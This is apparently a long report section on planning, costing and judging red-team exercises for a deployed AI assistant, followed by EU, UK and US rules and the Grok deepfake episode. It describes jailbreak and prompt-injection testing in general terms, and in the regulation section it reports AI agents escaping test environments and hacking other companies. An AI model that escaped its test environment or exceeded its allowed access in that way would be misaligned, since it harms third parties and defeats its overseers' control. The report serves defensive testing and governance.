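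Most deploying firms would probably do best to have a small internal group plan the exercise and keep the records, since that group will still be there when the next version arrives. Outsiders would handle security testing, specialist subjects and languages.

### A plan for the running example

The firm is about to launch its assistant in English and ten other languages. The table gives an illustrative plan in person-days.

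| Step | Security tester | Domain specialists | Native speakers | Tool engineer | Product owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the system, harms and pass marks | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Set up access and records | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Test | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 25 |
| Reproduce and rank findings | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Retest after fixes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Report and decide on release | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
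| Total | 20 | 13 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 63 |

The 63 days are about 500 hours, several times what a typical test took in the Singapore pilot. Most of the pilot's applications served a company's own staff and had a person checking the output, whereas this assistant answers the public directly. The firm should allow about seven weeks, including two for repairs by developers, whose time is not in the table.

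If employees did everything, the exercise would cost about $50,000 at the assumed rates. Hiring a specialist firm for the security tester's 20 days would raise that to about $74,000. A firm that cannot afford either could spend 12 days on its two or three worst risks, which is about what many firms in the pilot managed.

The five days of language testing give each of the ten languages half a day. That is short, but testers in the Singapore exercise had only three hours for English and their own language together, and every one of them broke at least one assistant in each. Those assistants were deliberately breakable, so failing to break the firm's product in half a day would be weak evidence that it is safe in that language. If testers do break it, the language needs more work.

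Each further round of retesting adds about 12 person-days. If the firm runs one full exercise a year and retests after four smaller updates, it needs 111 person-days, including 36 for the security tester. At that level, it should buy the security testing from outside instead of hiring someone full-time.

### When red-teaming is only for show

Some critics think companies use red-teaming mainly to reassure people. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) calls this "security theater", in which companies answer concerns about AI by pointing to exercises already under way. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) links the same worry to the lack of agreement on what an exercise should cover and how to judge it. Both criticisms can apply even when a team finds real faults, if the company advertises the exercise and ignores the findings.

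Problems inside a company can also make a sincere exercise ineffective. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience of it. The researchers found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stayed hidden until after release, and they partly blamed organisational resistance and inertia. They recommend red-teaming throughout development, when a product is easier to change. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but the advice is sound, because a fault found just before launch will probably lead to a dispute over the launch date.

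The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks in a red-team exercise does not mean the risks are low, since the outcome depends on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and whether the model has access to tools. Microsoft researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in common red-team metrics. In the plan above, the security tester, specialists and native speakers spend a total of 21 days on the main round of testing. If each completes 36 conversations a day with five exchanges in each, they will see about 3,800 exchanges, as many as the live assistant will handle in five and a half minutes.

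Bullwinkel and colleagues show that red-teaming can lead to repairs, as it did with the video application. However, they do not count how many findings product teams fixed or how many launches those teams delayed, which would be better evidence than the number of products tested. A firm that makes 10,000 attempts, announces that it blocked 99% of them and changes nothing has learned less than one that makes 200, fixes five faults and postpones a feature because of a sixth.

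The firm in the example can therefore judge its exercise by what happened to the findings. Each finding should have an owner, a deadline and a retest result, and the release decision should refer to the pass marks set at the start. If the testers find nothing, the firm should check the testing before it treats the result as good news. One cheap way is to switch off a filter in the test copy without telling the testers and see whether they notice.

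## Automated testing, outside testers and how much testing is enough

The human testers in the plan above can try only a few thousand exchanges. Software can make far more attempts for much less money, and outsiders may try things that the firm's own team would not. But testing can't prove that a product has no faults left, so the firm also needs a way to decide when to stop.

### How an automated run works

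An automated run has four parts. The target is the product under test. A generator supplies the test prompts, either from a fixed list or from a language model that rewrites them based on the target's replies. A judge, which may be a list of keywords, a filter or another language model, marks each reply as a pass or a failure. A store keeps the conversations and verdicts so people can check them and repeat the tests. The usual summary is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a reply the judge marks as a failure.

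PyRIT, an open toolkit that Microsoft (2024) released in February 2024, follows this pattern. ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems* lists its components as targets, datasets, attack strategies, a scoring engine and memory. The datasets and strategies make up the generator, the scoring engine is the judge, and the memory is the store. Microsoft (2025) has since built a "Red Teaming Agent" on PyRIT for its cloud customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) is also relevant to firms whose assistants can act for users. It tries the toolkit on threats such as misuse of the assistant's tools and looks for gaps.

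Other open tools include Nvidia's Garak, which scans a model for many known kinds of weakness, and Promptfoo, which runs tests the user describes in a configuration file. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, complain that all these tools take a lot of expertise to set up. Their company, Dreadnode, makes a rival tool in which an AI agent assembles the tests from plain-language instructions. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* recommends running PyRIT on a schedule and having human experts interpret the results and decide what to fix first.

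The store should keep enough detail for somebody to act on each finding. For each one, the tool in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) records a title, the type of risk, its severity, a suggested fix and the exact part of the conversation that established the fault. It also reports how many conversations the assessment took, which makes it easier to compare the cost of two runs.

### What an automated run costs

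The computing bill depends on the number of attempts and the number of tokens in each. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full Garak scan of up to 1,800 attempts cost about $15 and that using a language model as the judge added $5.25, or about 1.1 cents per attempt in total. One category of attack, with very long prompts, made up nearly half of the judge's input.

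Testing an assistant that carries out tasks uses many more tokens. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an automated tool that tests such assistants in simulated settings, including banking and travel. With Gemini 3.7 Flash running the attacks, finding each confirmed weakness in one set of tasks took about 135,000 tokens and cost 51 cents. A more complex set took 500,000 to 680,000 tokens per weakness, but the average cost stayed between $0.23 and $2.00 across all models and tasks. These costs are low partly because the attacks often worked, succeeding 16% to 54% of the time on the first set of tasks, depending on the model. If they had succeeded a hundredth as often, a weakness that cost 51 cents to find would have cost about $51.

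The judge's mistakes can cost more than the tokens, because a person has to check what it flags. The average cost of a confirmed finding is

c / (d × s) + R / precision

where c is the cost of an attempt, s is the share of attempts that really succeed, d is the judge's detection rate and R is the cost of checking one flag.

Suppose an attempt costs 1.1 cents, 1% of attempts succeed, the judge catches 90% of those, and a tester at $100 an hour spends three minutes checking each flag, which costs $5. The computing then costs $1.22 per finding. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, only 15% of its flags are correct, and checking costs about $32 per finding. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would reduce that to about $10, while halving the price of tokens would save only 61 cents. These figures are illustrative, but a firm should probably improve the judge before it looks for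 a cheaper model.

### When the judge is wrong

Erez and colleagues ran Garak against three models and had a language model judge the same replies as Garak's own judges. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The researchers then used another model as a reference, whose verdicts had matched a human's on 93% of a sample of 200 replies. Measured against that reference, Garak's judges, most of which follow fixed rules, were right 72% of the time in the disputed categories, compared with 89% for the language model.

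A firm can get most of the benefit by replacing only some of its judges. Replacing those with the most room for improvement raised accuracy to 82% for an extra 15 cents per scan, and to 89% for $1.66. Replacing all of them cost $5.25 and was hardly more accurate.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled the replies by hand and found 48 successful attacks, a success rate of 4.2% against one model and 5.0% against the other. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed about which model was weaker. OpenAI's free moderation filter agreed least with the human labels. It caught only 13 of the 48 successful attacks and flagged 45 replies that were not successful attacks.

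*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a similar reversal. An attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. A firm should therefore compare its own success rate with a published one only if both come from the same judge and the same attacks.

Disagreement between judges can also help find successful attacks. All eight judges in the Wan study agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and the remaining 112 contained 39 of the 48 successful attacks. A firm could run several cheap judges and have people read the replies on which the judges disagree, plus a small sample of the rest. A practitioner quoted in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) advises testing a judge on the specific task before relying on it.

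The firm should never use its live filter as the only judge of whether a reply is harmful, because any harmful reply that got past the filter would count as harmless. The run would show no failures, however many there were.

### Comparing people with software

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 security puzzles, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. People who used automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions eight. Successful manual attacks were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones.

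Both comparisons are biased. People who can write scripts are probably better testers anyway. The researchers' initial rules also labelled sessions of ten or fewer attempts as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up after five tries counted as working by hand. But, as the researchers acknowledge, few people would write a script for a puzzle they can solve in a few minutes, which makes manual work look faster than it is. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, which has an interest in automation.

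Human and automated attempts differ much more in price than in success rate. At the pace assumed in the plan above, a tester makes 180 attempts a day. If the tester costs $1,000 a day, each attempt costs about $5.60, or 500 times as much as an automated one. Human testing is still worth paying for if people find faults that the software would never find.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. The researchers retested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, broke all 12, mostly with success rates above 90%. In a contest with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of old attacks succeeded in none. The adapted automated attacks also did very well, so the clearest lesson is that testing that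 adapts to the defence works far better than a fixed list of attacks.

Automation has probably improved since these studies. Dheekonda and colleagues report that their agent succeeded in about 85% of attacks on Meta's Llama Scout without any human-written code, and that it cuts weeks of work to hours. They were testing their own company's tool against a 2025 model, so a firm should expect a lower rate on a current, filtered product. A sensible division of work is to have people find a promising line of attack and software try hundreds of variations on it.

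### Bounties

A bounty programme pays outsiders for valid findings, so it costs little in rewards if they find nothing. The largest payments are still for ordinary software flaws. OpenAI offers up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Payments for jailbreaks are lower. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a "universal" jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats its whole set of biological-safety questions. Participants must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic runs an ongoing programme for similar jailbreaks through HackerOne, a bounty company, and also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

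A bounty can attract a lot of work. In an earlier Anthropic bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, an average of about 16 hours each. Cunningham and colleagues largely followed its method to test Constitutional Classifiers++, and offered a maximum reward of between $25,000 and $35,000.

However, a strong defence can make a bounty unattractive. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version of that system and found one serious vulnerability. Even if it had earned the full $35,000, they would have made only about $20 per hour on average, excluding any smaller awards for partial successes. Skilled testers can earn more elsewhere, so a lack of reports may mean that the best people have stopped trying.

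A deploying firm also has to pay someone to read the reports, and should define narrowly what it will reward. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. The firm in the running example might pay for any repeatable method that gets the assistant to send a refund to the wrong customer.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring many testers together for a short time. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the best-known ones. Its spring 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes, and its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The contest that ran until 2 November 2026 had a $300,000 prize fund, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

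*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on another contest on the same platform, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. If that contest had paid out the spring event's prize fund of $171,800, each success would have cost about $20. That is at least ten times ASPIRE's cost per weakness, though the targets differed and many successes in either case may be variations on the same fault.

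A small firm can run a much cheaper contest. *APort Vault* (2026) describes one in which people tried to make a payment assistant send money to someone it was not allowed to pay. The prize fund was $6,500, but nobody won the $5,000 for the hardest of the five levels. The organisers therefore paid at most $1,500 in prizes for 4,371 usable attempts, plus the cost of running the event. About 98% of the attempts came in the first week, so a longer contest would have added little.

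Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members, but its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. Contests used to require little more than a talent for tricking chatbots, but current ones involve agents that browse the web and use other software, and setting up an attack takes much more technical skill.

### Government institutes and independent evaluators

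The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI all tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank them but do not report their hours, any fees or their individual results, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the tests were.

A deploying firm is unlikely to get this kind of help from government institutes, which concentrate on leading models and severe dangers. The firm can ask its provider for the results of such tests and hire a specialist firm to test its product. Gray Swan also runs private contests with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements, though Kahn describes these as a service for leading AI companies.

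Every evaluation contract should state whether the evaluator may publish its findings without the firm's approval. If the evaluator needs approval, the firm can keep unfavourable results from the public, even when the evaluator reports them honestly to the firm.

### The results for Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues described their tests in enough detail to show how hard it is to measure an improvement. Testers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. The researchers counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

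The table covers the four versions described earlier. The upper bounds are calculated from the counts and do not appear in the paper. If the true rate were higher than the bound, testers would have found so few vulnerabilities less than 5% of the time.

| Version | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Upper bound per 100,000 | Discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 2.97 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
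| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 2.79 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 1.85 | 33 hours on average |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 2.40 | 30 hours |

The researchers report that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt than the original design (the published counts give 2.1). But this result rests on only two vulnerabilities, and it could well be chance. The two versions had 15 vulnerabilities between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier. The probability that two or fewer of the 15 would do so is

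0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

A difference at least this favourable to the new version would therefore appear about a quarter of the time even if it was no better. The same calculation comparing the final version with the original gives a probability of about 0.15. Pooling the three newer versions, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives stronger evidence, with a probability of about 0.045. However, nobody planned that comparison in advance, and the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions along the way. The newer designs are probably harder to break, but it is impossible to tell from these data by how much.

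The discovery times are even harder to compare. The 27 and 100 hours cover only methods that answered all eight questions, while the 33 and 30 hours cover all serious vulnerabilities. Testers reported their own times, and two of the four figures each come from a single discovery. The paper notes that the final version had the longest minimum discovery time, but the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than the only discovery in another test.

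No participant in the bounty programme found a method that got answers to all eight questions past the two-classifier cascade. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme produced 569,000 queries in total, but that volume did not make up for the missing expertise.

### What a run without findings proves

Suppose testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

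p = 3 / n

The firm can then say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3/n. The filter tests discussed earlier used a slightly more cautious limit of about 3.7/n. The table's figures are illustrative and use the automated and human costs per attempt given above.

| Upper bound on the success rate | Attempts needed without a failure | Automated cost | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $3 | $1,700 |
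| 0.1% | 3,000 | $33 | $17,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $330 | $167,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | $33,000 | $17 million |

If the main round in the running example produced no failures in 3,800 exchanges, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.08%. At a million exchanges a day, there could still be up to 790 harmful replies daily.

Even this bound assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts in the same session are not. In the payment contest, 853 attempts at the hardest level failed, which gives a bound of 0.35%. Participants made about four attempts per session on average, so these probably came from around 220 sessions. Counting each session once raises the bound to about 1.4%.

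A much bigger problem is that the formula also assumes future attackers will resemble the testers. The experts who broke Anthropic's cascade were better than the bounty participants, so no calculation based on the participants' failures could have predicted the experts' success. A million automated attempts from one generator have the same weakness, because they may all be variations on a few ideas. The bound is most reliable for ordinary use, where the firm can take its test questions from real traffic.

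A low success rate is also less reassuring when the same person can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Against determined attackers, the firm should care more about how many hours a success takes and whether account monitoring would detect the failed attempts first.

### Deciding when to stop

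A firm can estimate how many faults remain by having two teams test the product separately and counting the faults that both find. If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10 and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones. Still, if the two lists hardly overlap, the firm has more testing to do.

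The firm can also compare the cost of finding the next fault with the value of finding it. Suppose testers need two days to find each new fault at first and ten days by the end of the exercise. At $1,000 a day, the next fault will cost at least $10,000 to find. That is worth paying for a fault that could let strangers read customers' records, but not for one that makes the assistant slightly rude. The firm should therefore stop testing for minor harms much earlier than for severe ones.

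For most firms, testing is enough when the product has met the pass marks and the latest round has found nothing serious, despite being done by people with the skill and time to find problems. The firm should record what it did not test, because the next exercise should start there.

### Regression tests

Regression tests are tests the firm keeps permanently to check for faults it has already repaired. It should run them after every change to the model, its instructions, its filters or the surrounding software.

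The organisers of the payment contest used their stored attacks in a similar way. They removed the layer that authorises payments and replayed the attacks against the same five levels, which let them measure what the layer had contributed. A firm can test each filter this way before deciding whether it is worth its cost.

Repeating each test once is not enough, because replies vary. If a supposedly fixed fault still appears in 5% of attempts, a single repeat will miss it 95% of the time, while 60 repeats have about a 95% chance of catching it. Repeating 200 stored tests 60 times each takes 12,000 attempts, which would cost about $130 at 1.1 cents each. The firm should also include harmless questions.

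Tests should go through the whole product, as a user's message would. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. A test that sends text straight to the filter would miss these bugs.

Stored tests become less useful over time because developers adjust the product until it passes them. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this and recommend regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests. The firm can also keep some tests secret from its developers and replace a few every month.

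### When to start a new exercise

Providers tie new rounds of testing to new models. Anthropic closed one bounty in May 2025 and moved its participants to another for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI also moves its biological-safety bounty to new models, and stopped accepting tests of GPT-5.5 in July 2026 once the bounty covered GPT-5.6. Firms that deploy these models have more kinds of change to watch for than providers do.

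| Event | Suggested testing |
|---|---|
| A small change to the instructions or a filter's threshold | Stored tests and harmless questions |
| A new version of the underlying model | Stored tests, a new automated run and a few days of human testing |
| A new action, such as issuing refunds | A human exercise focused on that action |
| A new language or group of users, such as teenagers | Testing by native speakers or specialists in that group |
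| A serious incident, or a jailbreak that is spreading publicly | Tests of that attack and its variations the same day, then a review of why earlier tests missed it |
| A year since the last full exercise | A new full exercise, even if little seems to have changed |

The firm may not notice some of these events. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and a supplier can adjust a rented filter. If the provider allows it, the firm should specify an exact model version and switch only after testing the new one. Otherwise it should run a sample of its stored tests every day, which costs a few dollars at these prices.

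## What regulators require of each firm

Firms do some of the moderation and testing described so far by choice and some because their contracts with model providers require it, and the law now also requires part of it. The EU regulates both models and products, the UK mainly regulates services on which people share or search for content, and the US has one narrow federal law and several state laws.

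### Who counts as a "provider" in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for "AI systems", the products people use. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that offers a chatbot under its own name is the "provider" of that system. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* says the transparency rules also apply to companies that build on somebody else's model. The firm in the running example is therefore a provider under EU law.

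The Act's "deployers" are organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, such as a newspaper that writes articles with a chatbot. A firm that read only the rules for deployers would miss most of its duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two new bans and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The dates below follow European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026.

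| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most other rules, with fines for model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans covering intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and the marking of output from systems already on the market before August |
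| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

### What model providers must do

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is among the most capable. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

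The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then test it, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice for these providers sets deadlines for the first report. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, with ten days for a death.

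Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In an early case about testing, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By 6 December, the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal proceedings that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

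Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU AI Act's research exemption covers testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies to a test that was meant to stay in a closed environment but did not, though some lawyers argue that such tests are exempt. The distinction is clearer for firms that deploy AI products. A red-team exercise on a private copy of the product is exempt, but a trial launch to a small group of customers probably is not.

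### When changing a model makes a firm its provider

A firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model could become subject to the model provider's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model, a level few deploying firms will approach.

A common approximation for the number of operations in training is 6 × parameters × tokens. By this estimate, fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or roughly 550,000 times the amount used in fine-tuning. These figures are illustrative, but the gap is so large that better estimates would hardly matter.

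Changing a system's purpose is much more likely to cause trouble. If a firm turns a general assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that include risk management, human oversight and keeping logs. The Omnibus then requires the original system's supplier to help by providing documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a firm should check for such a statement before it starts building.

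Firms that rent only a model have a separate protection when they use it in a high-risk system. The supplier must agree in writing what information, access and help it will give, and the Omnibus makes breaches punishable by fines. This could give firms more information about the model than most standard contracts do.

### Telling users and marking the output

Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI by the time the conversation starts, unless this is obvious. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* points out that burying a notice in the terms and conditions or calling the product an "assistant" is not enough. If children are likely to use the chatbot, they must be able to understand the notice.

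Agents have to disclose more. If the assistant in the running example writes to a user's landlord, it should say that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

The company offering the system must also add machine-readable marks to the text, images, sound and video the system generates, and provide a means of detection. Standard editing that does not substantially change what the user supplied is exempt. Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has not found any single technique that meets the standard, so companies need a combination, such as metadata and a watermark.

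A firm that rents its model will struggle to mark text as AI-generated on its own. Metadata disappears when a user copies a reply into an email. A text watermark slightly changes the odds of particular words as the model writes, and normally only the company running the model can do that. The Commission therefore encourages model providers to build in marking, but the legal duty stays with the firm whose name is on the product. That firm should ask the provider what marks the model adds, then check that they survive the firm's own processing, such as image compression.

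In June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code for marking and labelling AI-generated content (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission and the EU's AI Board accept the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

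The Act requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Text that an editor has reviewed and takes responsibility for is exempt. A private person making a deepfake for friends is also exempt, although the image generator must still mark the file.

### Who enforces the EU rules

OpenAI and the example firm would answer to different regulators for their chatbots. The AI Office supervises most products whose maker also trained the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other products, so a complaint about the example firm's assistant would go to one of them, even if the fault lay in the model.

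The AI Office can inspect premises, make a company's promises legally binding and order it to preserve data. If a company ignores an order, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office can also charge a company that broke the rules for the full cost of the investigation.

Fines for most breaches, including breaches of the transparency rules, can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a banned practice, the limit is 7% or €35 million. The higher figure normally applies, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower one. The Omnibus gives "small mid-caps", the next size up, the same relief for ordinary breaches but not for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €3 million for failing to label its chatbot, but up to €35 million for a banned practice. Within these limits, authorities have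 to keep fines proportionate.

### Chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 was designed more for social networks and search engines than for chatbots. Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces it, explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

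Small product decisions can therefore change the law that applies. If the firm's assistant answers only from the model and the user's own messages, the Act does not cover it, however harmful the replies. If the firm adds a page where users can share their conversations, it has to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content on that page, take illegal material down quickly and handle complaints. If it adds web search, it also has duties for what users find in the results. Even then, the Act does not cover everything the chatbot generates. A picture that a user makes in private, without a search, is normally covered only if it is pornographic, and the service then needs effective age checks.

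Ofcom said in February that any extension of its powers was up to the government and Parliament, and that ministers were looking at how to regulate chatbots. A firm entering the UK should check whether the law has since changed. Duties on platforms are already growing. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

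The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to cut off a service's payments or block it in the UK. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety admits that fines are hard to collect from foreign companies with no UK assets (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom can start the court process only while a breach continues, so a site can block UK users to avoid an order and return later.

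### Federal and state law in the US

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

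That duty applies to services open to the public that are mainly a forum for users' content. It probably covers an app built around a public gallery of users' pictures, but not a one-to-one assistant. The 48 hours include weekends, so a firm with such a gallery must act on a Friday evening request by Sunday evening.

New York and California also regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain something like a personal relationship. Both states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. New York requires a reminder that the user is talking to AI at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. California requires reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. From July 2027, companies must report their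 number of crisis referrals to California each year.

California's law exempts bots used only for customer service, which would cover an insurer's claims assistant. It is less clear whether the law exempts a general assistant that remembers its users and chats about their lives. A firm offering one could reasonably follow the suicide protocol anyway, since it needs one whether or not the law applies.

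State laws on frontier models apply to model providers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. A deploying firm has none of these duties, but it may see an incident first, which is another reason to have a named contact at the provider.

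### The Grok images

In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, and within days users were making realistic sexualised images of real women and girls. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, users could get Grok to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports an estimate by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics that the tool generated at least 6,700 sexual images over 5 and 6 January, more than two a minute.

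xAI made the model, and X embedded a version of it in its social network, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains. xAI was therefore the model provider, while X was both a deploying firm and the platform where the images spread. The two companies belonged to the same group, but UK law treated them very differently.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January.

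Ofcom could not investigate xAI over illegal images made in the standalone Grok app, because users don't share anything with each other there. It could only consider whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. An illegal image made in the app might therefore fall under the Act only once someone posted it on X. The UK's data protection regulator could go further. On 3 February, it opened an investigation into how X and xAI had developed and deployed Grok, and whether they had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Three days later, it became a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, so users could break the law even where Ofcom had no power over the chatbot.

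Ofcom is still examining whether X did enough about illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, reports that some accounts without age verification could still be used to view pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children without reaching a finding. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. X announced a fix within days, so public pressure seems to have changed the product faster than the legal process did.

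The episode changed EU law. In March, members of the European Parliament agreed to ban AI-generated intimate images made without consent, and the final version has applied since 2 December. It bans systems intended to make such images or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce them without major technical changes, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and corrects reported misuse. Grok, as users described it in early January, would probably have fallen under the second ban, but the law came too late to apply to those events.

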